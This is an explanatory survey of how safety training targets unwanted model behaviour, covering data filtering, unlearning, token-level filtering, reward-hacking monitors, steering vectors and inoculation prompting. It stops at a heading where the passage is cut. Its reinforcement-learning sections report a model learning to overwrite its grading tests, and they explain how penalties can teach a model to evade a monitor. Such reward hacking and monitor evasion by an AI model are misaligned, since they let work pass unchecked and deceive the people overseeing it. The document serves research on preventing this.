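# Label-based and label-free targeting in AI safety training

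## What it means to target a behaviour in training

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gets its abilities and habits from training on large amounts of text and, later, on feedback about its own answers. Developers often want to remove something the model has learned, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, a habit of flattering users, or a tendency to cheat on programming tasks. To remove it by training, they first have to specify what the training process should act on, which is called the target of the intervention. The target might be a set of documents, a set of the model's answers, or some part of the model's internal workings.

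Label-based targeting marks individual training examples according to whether they show the unwanted behaviour. Label-free targeting leaves the examples unmarked and infers the target from another source, such as a small set of matched good and bad answers or a pattern in the model's internals. The reasons for avoiding labels are largely practical. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that good labels are expensive at the scale of modern training sets. Developers therefore fall back on keyword lists and small classifiers, which remove harmless text and miss text that is recognisably harmful only in context.

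### Three places to intervene

A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a piece of text. They change with every input, and researchers can study them to see how the model represents that input. In a training step, software measures how far the model's prediction was from the example and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction.

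The earliest way to target a behaviour is to filter the training data, removing the offending documents before training starts so that they never produce a gradient. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with text on dual-use biology, meaning legitimate science that could also help an attacker. They had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject, and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strict filter dropped every flagged document, while a milder version used a trained classifier to choose which flagged documents to keep. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material, though they could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt.

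Unlearning starts from a finished model that already has the knowledge or habit. The developer trains the model a little more to remove the effect of one set of data, the forget set, while preserving the effect of another, the retain set. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations on forget text toward a random vector while holding its activations on retained text in place (Glarou and Jaggi, *DETER*, 2026).

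Unlearning takes far less compute than training again from scratch, but further training tends to undo it. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. After unlearning with RMU, 13 million tokens of biology text restored the knowledge to its baseline level. When they instead filtered out the biology articles before training, it took 85 million. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with medical text and a model of about a billion parameters, applying RMU to an already filtered model raised the retraining an attacker needed only from 0.10 to 0.15 million tokens, averaged over three retraining runs.

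The third place is the reward. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same prompt rather than imitating a supplied text. The answers differ because generation involves chance, and a program, a person or another model scores each one. The update then makes answers with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely, as *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) explains for three common algorithms. In one of these, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the average is taken over the answers to the same prompt. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a scheme that gives +2 for a correct final answer and −2 for a wrong one. If one answer in four is correct, the group's average is −1. The correct answer scores 3 points above that average and becomes more likely, while each wrong answer scores 1 point below it and becomes less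 likely.

The training update depends on an answer's score, regardless of how the answer earned it. A model that overwrites the tests that grade its program can get the same reward as one that solves the problem, and the update strengthens both behaviours. Overwriting the tests is an example of reward hacking. To target reward hacking, a developer needs a monitor, which is any detector (a rule, a small classifier or another language model) that flags suspicious answers. The developer can then lower the reward of flagged answers (a penalty) or drop them from the update (screening).

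Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) divide interventions more finely in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, by whether they change the data, the prompt, the activations or the reward. They argue that all four keep an unwanted concept from getting credit in the update. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after planting traits such as overconfidence in 5% of its later training prompts. Each kind of intervention could reduce the planted traits, but deleting individual tokens worked less reliably on traits that spread through a whole answer.

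### How much people have to supply

The most demanding arrangement labels every example, though in practice no team reads them all. In *Deep Ignorance*, software labelled the roughly 410 million documents in the pretraining data. Human judgement entered earlier, when O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 documents. About 74,000 of these came with labels from the makers of a biosecurity benchmark, and language models had rewritten or labelled the rest. Labelling whole documents is also imprecise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that only around 23% of documents in its corpus contained no medical tokens at all, which supports filtering tokens instead.

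A developer can also label only some of the data. Shilov and colleagues divide a training set into examples that a classifier confidently marks as harmful, examples it confidently marks as harmless, and an unlabelled remainder. They use this division for gradient routing, in which labelled harmful examples can update only a chosen part of the network, which the developer later deletes. The unlabelled share can be large. In one experiment, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its ability to use Spanish. Even with perfect labels, three quarters of the English text was unlabelled.

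With a contrast set, researchers label a small collection of examples made for the purpose and leave the training data unlabelled. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, used about a thousand matched pairs to teach a model a new word for an unwanted trait. Each pair held one request and two answers to it, one with the trait and one without. Because the request is the same, the topic stays fixed and little except the trait should differ between the answers. Other researchers use such sets to find an activation direction for the behaviour, by subtracting the average activations on one side of the set from those on the other.

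Human input can be reduced to little more than naming the behaviour. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, made 800 pairs by inserting the words "honest" and "dishonest" into template sentences, and used them to steer Gemma-3-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Clark compares this to labelling the centres of two clusters instead of every point in them. The training finds an axis but does not determine which end is honest, so Clark still needs a small validation set to identify it.

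In inoculation prompting, the developer targets a bad behaviour by putting a written instruction that asks for it in front of training examples that show it. The model associates the behaviour with the instruction, and shows less of it once the instruction is removed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that one general instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost completely stopped three narrow harmful datasets from making models misbehave in unrelated areas. Anthropic has used the technique in training its Claude models, according to Africa and Holmes. The instruction takes little effort to write, but if a dataset mixes good and bad examples, someone still has to decide which ones it goes in front of.

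Signals at the far end specify no behaviour. The term "label-free" can mislead here, because in much of the reinforcement learning literature it means that the reward comes from the model's own outputs. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses it this way. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) describes two such rewards. One rewards sampled answers that agree with the majority vote. The other rewards the model's certainty, measured by how far its predictions are from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Both are meant to produce correct answers without an answer key, not to remove misconduct, and if most of the sampled answers share a mistake, the majority vote rewards it. *Learning What to Practice* also notes that one majority-vote method improved at first but collapsed in longer runs.

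An example closer to safety training uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained without labels to split a model's activations into many features. Bhalla and colleagues predicted what Llama-3.1-8B would learn from a public dataset of preferred and rejected answers by looking for features that differed between the two sides. Across the whole dataset, the predictions fitted the later changes well (an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). They also showed that the data taught the model to refuse fewer unsafe requests, a side effect nobody had to name in advance. However, the dataset came with preference labels, and a user still had to look at the results and decide which changes were unwanted.

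### Why "label-free" is a matter of degree

Even without labels, human influence on training is hard to avoid. *Position* (Lao, 2026) makes this argument for computer vision, where researchers routinely call methods "unsupervised" if they use no labels. People shape unlabelled data before any algorithm processes it. Photographers centre their subjects, and dataset builders choose which pictures to include. People also choose the training objective. A common one treats a picture and its mirror image as the same, which is sensible for most objects but harmful for road signs, where flipping the picture can reverse the meaning.

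Lao accepts that every learning system rests on human choices, but rejects the conclusion that the distinction between supervised and unsupervised is mostly a matter of words. Lao argues that because assumptions are unavoidable, researchers should state them; otherwise it is difficult to work out why a method succeeds or where it will fail. Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of annotation. People still have to specify the objective, define the classes and provide seed examples, and AI-generated labels amplify this human input without replacing it.

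Lao's evidence is about images, but the point seems to apply to safety training too. Someone who puts together a thousand pairs of reckless and careful answers has decided what counts as reckless. SAE features have no names until a person or a model names them. Even Clark's two words depend on a model that has already learned from human writing how people use "honest".

The arrangements differ in how many human judgements they use and how much each one affects training. One wrong label among 100,000 affects a single document, while a badly chosen set of pairs can misdirect the whole training run. So a method with less human input does not necessarily make fewer mistakes, and its mistakes may be of a different kind.

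### How a target can be wrong

Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. If a filter flags 100 documents and 44 are hazardous, its precision is 44%. Recall is the share of bad items that get flagged. A filter that catches 49 of 50 hazardous documents has a recall of 98%. A developer can usually raise precision by accepting lower recall, or the reverse.

These two percentages are close to those of a real filter, the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues measured a precision of 44% and a recall of 98% on a test set of 30,330 documents, and the list flagged a little over 8% of the documents in their pretraining data. (Shilov and colleagues attribute the same figures to a "classifier", but they belong to the keyword list alone.) Neither paper applies these rates to a million documents. Rounded to 8%, the flagging rate gives 80,000 flagged documents, of which 44%,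 or 35,200, are hazardous. If those are 98% of all the hazardous documents, there are about 35,920 in total, and the filter misses about 720.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 35,200 | 44,800 | 80,000 |
| Kept | about 720 | about 919,280 | 920,000 |

More than half of what the filter removes is harmless. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this so that the filter would miss as little as possible, and in their setting it reduced general performance only slightly. With the strict filter, a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average score on four general tests fell from 56.05% to 55.53%, while its average on two tests of hazardous biology fell from 39.66% to 29.90%. A developer who wanted to keep a model good at biology might judge the trade-off differently.

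We can't tell from the recall figure which 720 documents got through. They may be the result of random label error, meaning mistakes that don't depend on a document's content, as when an annotator misclicks on one document in fifty. Or they may all fall in a coverage gap, a whole kind of misbehaviour that the labels or the detector never mark. For example, a monitor that looks for overwritten tests will never flag a program that hard-codes the expected answers. Recall can be 98% in both cases, but with a coverage gap the model trains on everything the data contain about the missed kind of misbehaviour.

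Distribution shift is a difference between the data a developer used to identify the target and the data or model to which the developer applies it. It occurs, for example, when a classifier trained on journal articles has to screen news stories. O'Brien and colleagues had this problem because nearly all their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, while hazardous knowledge on the web could also appear in lectures, news articles or exam questions. They had a language model rewrite papers in those other forms and added labels for about 75,000 web documents. Testing on web documents matters because a filter can be less precise on them. The keyword list's precision fell from 58% on test documents drawn from the benchmark's own collections to 44% once the test included web documents, while its recall stayed at 98%.

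The keyword list's 44% precision may not hold on ordinary web text either. About 36% of the test documents were hazardous, surely far more than in a web crawl, and precision tends to fall as the target gets rarer. In another version of the filter, the classifier checked every flagged document and removed only those scoring above 0.5, which was just 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If the classifier were right every time, the keyword list's precision on web text would be about 11%, and some 71,000 of the 80,000 documents removed in the example would be harmless. The 11% estimate is probably too low, because a threshold of 0.5 is lenient. O'Brien and colleagues used 0.0105 for their main models.

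## The case for labelling each example

O'Brien and colleagues could measure figures such as the keyword list's 44% precision only because they had labelled documents to test it on. Supporters of per-example labels regard this ability to measure errors as the labels' main advantage. A label records a decision about one document, token or answer, so other people can look at the same item and disagree. A developer can check a sample to estimate how often the labels are wrong, find the common mistakes, and correct them before paying for a training run.

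Labelling also forces a developer to write down what is unwanted. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, virology and human physiology, but excludes psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and cosmetic surgery. Some of these choices are debatable, but anyone can see where the boundary is and propose moving it.

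An audit of labels can be useful even when it finds many errors. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used an existing safety classifier to score about 500 million documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Claude Opus 4.6 then re-rated 975 of the documents that had scored 5, confirming only 2.7% as severe and judging 61% benign. Typical false alarms were website registration records, safety data sheets and source code, so a developer can see what to fix. However, the audit covered only documents with scores of 3 or more, so it can't show how much harmful text the classifier missed.

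People can also do the checking without labelling every example. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that volunteers labelled a representative sample of the instruction data for the Apertus language model. The team used this sample to compare several classifiers, then used the one they chose to label the whole dataset.

### Filtering by document

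*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the whole process. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They started with written rules about which content is harmful. They had no labelled documents, so they generated harmless examples by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ordinary science questions, and harmful examples by having a version without the usual refusals answer hazardous ones.

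They used these documents to compare detectors, ranging from a list of dangerous names to a large model prompted with the rules. They scored most of the detectors by F1, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if precision (P) and recall (R) are both high. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* would get about 0.61. The prompted large model scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94.

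Running the large model on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the small one gave every document a harmfulness score. Chen and colleagues removed the documents above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. For comparison, they trained another model on the same number of unfiltered documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant drop on their tests of harmless abilities.

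The high F1 scores did not guarantee that a filter would work in training. When Chen and colleagues added the prompted large model as a second check, the filter stopped working, and the model trained on its output did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they had used for testing. They found the problem by training models on the output of each filter and comparing the results. They also read samples of the flagged documents and found the kind of content they meant to remove.

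### Filtering by token

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. Rathi and Radford trained a document classifier that marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical by their token labels. Removing the documents would also discard the other half. Unflagged documents can still contain medical fragments, and models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages.

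They therefore labelled individual tokens and tried two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model reads the whole text, but the training software ignores its predictions of the medical tokens. Suppose a sentence says that a nurse inserted a catheter and went to lunch. The model isn't trained to predict "inserted a catheter", but it can use those words as context when it learns to predict "went to lunch". In token removal, the software also replaces the medical words with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. Masking keeps the text coherent but may let the model learn something about what the medical words mean. Removal prevents this, but it leaves gaps in the text.

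The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. Small models can learn medicine, and it is closely related to biology, which the filtering was meant to preserve. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. To compare the two units of filtering, they varied the threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model each time. For the same damage to medical prediction, token filtering did less damage to biology prediction.

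Their main measure of success is the effective compute slowdown. A language model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts text, falls in a regular way as developers spend more compute on training. For an unfiltered model, it roughly follows

L(C) = kC^(−α),

where C is the compute and k and α are constants fitted to the results. Now take a filtered model trained with compute C_f and measure its loss on medical text. The fitted curve gives the smaller amount of compute, C_b, with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. The slowdown is C_f/C_b. For the largest models, it was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. In other words, an unfiltered model could match the medical performance of the token-filtered one with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

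The figure of 7,000 is a ratio of compute, and it does not mean that the model knows 7,000 times less medicine. Since α is usually small, modest differences in loss turn into large ratios of compute. If α were 0.1, for example, a loss 2.4 times as high would produce a ratio of 7,000. The estimate also seems to rest on some extrapolation. When developers increase the data in proportion to the parameters, as Rathi and Radford did, compute grows roughly with the square of model size. Their largest model would then have used about 900 times the compute of the smallest, so a slowdown of 7,000 lies beyond the range of sizes they report.

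The other tests support the same conclusion and don't depend on the curve. After further training to answer questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in other sciences. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the token-filtered models' written answers to be at least ten times less correct than those of the unfiltered model. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

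### Where the token labels came from

Nobody had a large collection of text with every medical token marked, and paying people to make one would have been slow. Rathi and Radford instead got their labels from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 16,000 features, trained on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B.

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided from the description whether the feature was medical. The researchers dropped features whose descriptions fitted poorly, leaving 600. They then marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their average). Requiring two features reduced false alarms, since a general health feature might also respond to biochemistry. Next, they marked any token beside a medical one if at least one medical feature was active on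 it at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. This last step marks whole phrases, including the "insert the" before "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute, and SAEs tend to be worse than simple probes at classification. So the researchers used the SAE labels only to train a small probe, which learned to reproduce them on 8.2 million tokens from 128,000 documents, half of them medical. The probe uses the activations of two small language models, one processing the text forwards and the other backwards. It needs context from both sides because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. The final version, with 224 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.894 on a test set of web pages, while a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters scored 0.812.

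Rathi and Radford improved the classifier in several steps between those two scores, used each version to filter 20% of the tokens, and trained models on the filtered data. Classifiers with better scores generally made better filters. This is some support for labels, since it suggests that improving the measured score also improves the filtering. The pattern didn't hold for the synthetic test documents of Chen and colleagues.

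The F1 of 0.894 measures the probe's agreement with the SAE's labels, which contain mistakes. Rathi and Radford say these mistakes are partly systematic, and they hoped the probe would learn the general pattern without copying every error. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a doctor would agree with the probe, which would require a separate set of human labels.

For training purposes, this method is label-based, since every token gets a mark that determines what happens to it. But the marks came from an unsupervised method, for which language models supplied the names and people supplied the definition of medicine. *NExT-Guard* (2026) combines SAE features and labels in another way. It marks a token as unsafe only if a relevant SAE feature is active and the whole text already has an unsafe label, which prevents false alarms in harmless texts. SAEs may not be necessary. Rathi and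 Radford also had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents and gave every token the label of the text around it. Probes trained on these coarse labels made only slightly worse filters.

### Labels for knowledge and labels for habits

Filtering might make it harder to train a model to refuse harmful requests, because the model may need to know something about a harmful subject to refuse requests about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others, with three runs each. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model learned to recognise material it hadn't been trained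 on, which is easier than recognising harm.

Filtering pretraining data may work less well for habits than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text, even after safety training. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. If this is right, labelling pretraining documents is a poor way to stop a model from cheating, and a developer would do better to label cheating when it appears in the model's answers.

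### Labels in reinforcement learning

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, built an environment to study this. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 992 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. The grading software called a function named run_tests(). If the model's answer defined its own function with that name, the new function replaced the real one, so the model could get any answer approved. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not this loophole.

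Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without an intervention, it found the loophole, usually after 80 to 100 training steps. At the end of training, it reward hacked in 79% of its answers to new problems, averaged over three runs. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but overwrote the tests anyway. Its replacement function sometimes did nothing and sometimes printed the results without checking them.

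The researchers still had the original tests, so they could label every answer with certainty. They counted an answer as reward hacking if it passed the model's own tests but failed the original ones. They then tried both a penalty and screening with these labels. A correct answer earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for proper formatting, and the penalty subtracted 3 points from a flagged answer.

The difference is easiest to see with five invented answers to the same problem. The last three columns show how far each answer's reward is above or below the group average. (The actual algorithm also rescales these numbers.)

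| Answer | Original reward | No intervention | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 | +1.2 | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| Correct, but overwrites the tests | 3.5 | +1.2 | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| Reward hack | 3.5 | +1.2 | −1.2 | dropped |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

With the penalty, reward hacking fell to about 0%, the same as before training. With screening, it was 0.9%, again averaged over three runs. Both sets of models also solved more problems honestly than models trained in an environment with no loophole. This surprised the researchers, and they couldn't fully explain it.

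The model still learned some reward hacking under screening, even though the labels were perfect and no flagged answer entered an update. The second row of the table suggests why. An answer that solves the problem and also overwrites the tests doesn't count as reward hacking, so it stays in the update and earns full reward. The model can therefore keep learning to write its own test function, and once it has that habit, it may hack any problem it fails to solve. Wong and colleagues found that attempts to overwrite the tests persisted and grew during screening, and full hacks slowly increased with them. Training with the penalty also reinforces correct answers that overwrite the tests, but it makes hacks less likely, which works against the habit.

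The labels contained no errors by the researchers' definition, but the definition left out a closely related behaviour. A broader label that flagged any attempt to overwrite the tests might prevent that behaviour, but it would also penalise or discard some correct solutions, which are scarce on hard problems.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each setting ten times in a later version of the environment. All ten runs on the standard problems without a monitor ended in reward hacking, which gives more confidence that the loophole reliably produces cheating. They also give a reason to prefer screening to a penalty when the monitor is a real probe or language model with weaknesses to exploit. A penalty gives the model more information about what the monitor detects, which can help it learn to avoid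 detection. Perfect labels have no such weaknesses, so the 2025 results show what labels can do at their best.

### What labels cost, and when they arrive

The most common objection is expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs among the difficulties of filtering large datasets, along with filtering errors and damage to data quality. But the compute required can be small. O'Brien and colleagues ran their classifier only on documents that the keyword list had flagged, and estimate that it used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 specialised processors. It's hard to say how typical this is because developers often don't publish how much data they filtered or how much compute it took, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out.

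The human work is harder to reduce. Someone has to define each harm, collect examples of it and check the detector's results, then repeat much of this for the next harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of sexual content and personal data, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. Some subjects are also hard to define clearly. Attacking a computer system takes largely the same knowledge as defending it, and *Open Technical Problems* treats it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

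Even a good definition may not pick out the right text. A developer wants to remove whatever teaches the model a dangerous ability, but a classifier can only recognise text about the subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential tokens may look innocent and pass the filter. They argue that the large slowdowns show that text about medicine is a good enough proxy for text that teaches medicine. Finer labels aren't always better. Glarou and Jaggi, who train models to suppress medical knowledge during pretraining, found that applying the suppression only to medical tokens did less harm to biology but also made the knowledge easier to restore. They think errors in the token labels may be partly responsible.

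The more serious difficulty, especially in pretraining, is that labels have to exist before training can use them, and a developer may not yet know what to label. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training than when it was used from the start. A developer who recognises a hazard halfway through therefore loses most of the benefit of filtering.

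Having to identify a hazard in advance may not matter much for biological weapons, because experts can list what they're worried about years ahead. It's a bigger problem for reward hacking. Wong and colleagues had perfect labels because they knew about the loophole and had kept the original tests, and they caution that hacks in real use are likely to be more varied and harder to characterise. A developer can train once, label any cheating they find, and then train again with a monitor. This requires at least one extra run and only helps with the kinds of cheating that someone noticed.

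## The case for inferring the target from contrast sets and activations

Labels miss behaviour that nobody has anticipated, and they can't help with answers that are too complicated for the labeller to judge. The argument for inferring the target is that a model may already represent the difference between, for example, reckless and careful advice. If so, a developer can find that difference in the model's activations and use it in training without labelling each training example.

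Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas, shows why it might be necessary to infer the target. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared. None of the training examples praised a dictator, so a labeller looking for that behaviour would have found nothing to mark. A labeller could have marked the code as insecure, but would have needed to know that the insecurity mattered, and the same label would have fitted the security-course version equally well.

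Clark argues more generally that as models become more capable, people will find it harder to tell a good answer from one that only looks good, so training on their ratings will reward looking good. An objective that refers only to the model's activations avoids this problem because it uses no human ratings. Clark also cites evidence that internal representations become more structured as models grow, so this approach might improve just as human judgement falls behind. However, if a developer uses an activation score as a reward, the model may likewise learn to lower the score while keeping the behaviour.

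### Finding a direction

To find an activation direction for recklessness, a developer collects reckless and careful answers, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer (one of the model's successive stages of processing). The direction is the difference between the two averages. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the formula as

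u = (1/|D₊|) Σ a(p) − (1/|D₋|) Σ a(q),

where p runs over the set D₊ of examples that show the behaviour, q runs over the set D₋ of examples that don't, and a(·) is the model's activations on an example. If no matched examples are available, researchers sometimes use the whole dataset as D₋.

Nadaf's model has 5,120 activations per token at each layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take four invented answers:

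| Answer | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| Reckless | (6, 4) | 6.8 |
| Careful | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Careful | (3, 0) | 1.8 |

The reckless answers average (5, 5) and the careful ones (2, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). An answer's score is its projection onto the direction, or 0.6 times its first activation plus 0.8 times its second. The average score is 7 for the reckless answers and 2 for the careful ones, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 4.5. A new answer with activations (5, 3) scores 5.4 and falls on the reckless side. The direction therefore works as a simple probe, and developers can also use the scores to rank training data.

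Methods differ in where they read the activations and how they combine them. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two common ones. Contrastive Activation Addition reads the activations at the last token of each example and averages the differences over many pairs. Representation Engineering also compares pairs, but uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most.

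### Who supplies the contrast

Clark distinguishes supervised steering, where people decide which of two outputs is positive, from self-supervised steering, where they only name an axis. By this definition, Contrastive Activation Addition is supervised, while Representation Engineering and Clark's own method, AntiPaSTO, are self-supervised. AntiPaSTO's paired prompts differ only in whether they begin "You are honest" or "You are dishonest", and the method stops before the model answers.

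At that point the two sets of activations are about 95% the same. If the model continued, it might give the capital of France as "Paris" in one case and "Berlin" in the other. Clark reasons that the remaining 5% must contain whatever makes the answers differ. This assumes the information is concentrated in the last token's activations, though the model can also draw on earlier tokens when it writes.

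AntiPaSTO trains a small modification of the model instead of using the average difference directly. The modification is trained so that turning it up or down moves the activations in opposite directions along the honesty axis while keeping the text coherent. Clark tested the result on 1,360 moral dilemmas unlike the training prompts. With Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 6.9 times as high as simple prompting on a measure of how well each method controlled the answers, while steering with a fixed vector failed entirely. The scores varied considerably over three runs, and larger models needed more tuning. So a direction found without output labels can transfer to new situations, but the simplest way of finding one may not be good enough.

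Some methods fall between Clark's two categories. A persona vector is a difference-of-means direction for a character trait, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract one from a plain description of the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this process. GPT-4.1 wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 50 questions, and the model answered each question ten times under each instruction, giving 5,000 answers. Another model scored them, and the researchers normally kept only pairs in which one answer showed the trait and the other did not. No person had to read the answers, but every answer in the contrast set still got a label, so only the training data was unlabelled.

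### Using a direction in training

*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced preventative steering. The developer adds the recklessness direction to the activations, rather than subtracting it, while the model trains on the suspect data, then stops adding it before deployment. In the example, adding (3, 4) to the careful answer at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 6), the position of a reckless answer.

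Adding the vector during training works because training changes parameters only to reduce errors. If the vector already makes reckless answers likely, the model predicts the reckless training examples well, so training changes its parameters little. Removing the vector afterward then removes most of the recklessness. Riché and colleagues multiplied the vector by 5 and added it at one layer and at every token.

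Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, removes the direction instead. During training, software subtracts each activation's component along the direction, so its score becomes zero. The answer at (5, 3), which scored 5.4, becomes (5, 3) − 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.76, −1.32). The software does this both while the model processes text and while computing the gradient, so the model has to learn the task without using the direction.

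According to Riché and colleagues, the original method finds its directions by comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the suspect data, so nobody has to write contrasting answers. But the comparison yields several candidate directions, and a person or another model must read the texts that activate each one and decide which directions are undesirable.

Developers can also use a direction to change the reward. An answer with reward r and score s gets a new reward of r − λs, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reckless answer at (4, 6) and the careful one at (1, 2) both earn a reward of 3, and λ is 0.2. The reckless answer then gets 3 − 0.2 × 7.2 = 1.56, and the careful one gets 3 − 0.2 × 2.2 = 2.56.

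Riché and colleagues compared several of these methods in nine setups, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and apparently one training run per result. The training data always showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one setup, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on French answers that recommended dangerous extreme sports. The aim was to teach it to answer in French without making it misaligned. Among the existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs on average. Concept ablation did worse, but the researchers took its directions from a separately trained model, so this may not be a fair test of the original method.

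Their own method, the inoculation adapter, replaces the vector with a small set of extra parameters. They train the parameters to produce the unwanted trait, freeze them while the model learns from the mixed data, and then discard them. The adapters gave better trade-offs on average than the other methods, but the confidence intervals were wide.

### Inoculation prompting and its side effects

Inoculation prompting uses the same idea as preventative steering, but with a written instruction instead of a vector. Riché and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used it in a company's real reinforcement learning runs and reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. The models could still learn to hack, but the instruction mainly stopped the hacking from leading to worse behaviour elsewhere. The instruction can also make a model try more hacks during reinforcement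 learning, since it presents hacking as acceptable.

Inoculation prompting works only if its instruction produces the unwanted behaviour. Riché and colleagues tested three cases in which the instruction didn't: a cipher the model hadn't learned, hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, and flattery from a model without instruction training. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in these cases, while preventative steering worked well in two of them. However, the model showed the traits so rarely that no contrast pair passed the usual selection rule, and the researchers had to relax the rule. Finding a steering direction therefore also depends on getting the model to show some of the behaviour.

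A more serious problem is that the model may learn to misbehave only when a prompt resembles the instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that statements of a similar form could bring the misalignment back, even if they meant the opposite. In Riché and colleagues' tests, such prompts included "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes narrowing these triggers by treating mixed and clean training examples differently, but this requires the developer to know which examples are which.

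### One explanation for four methods

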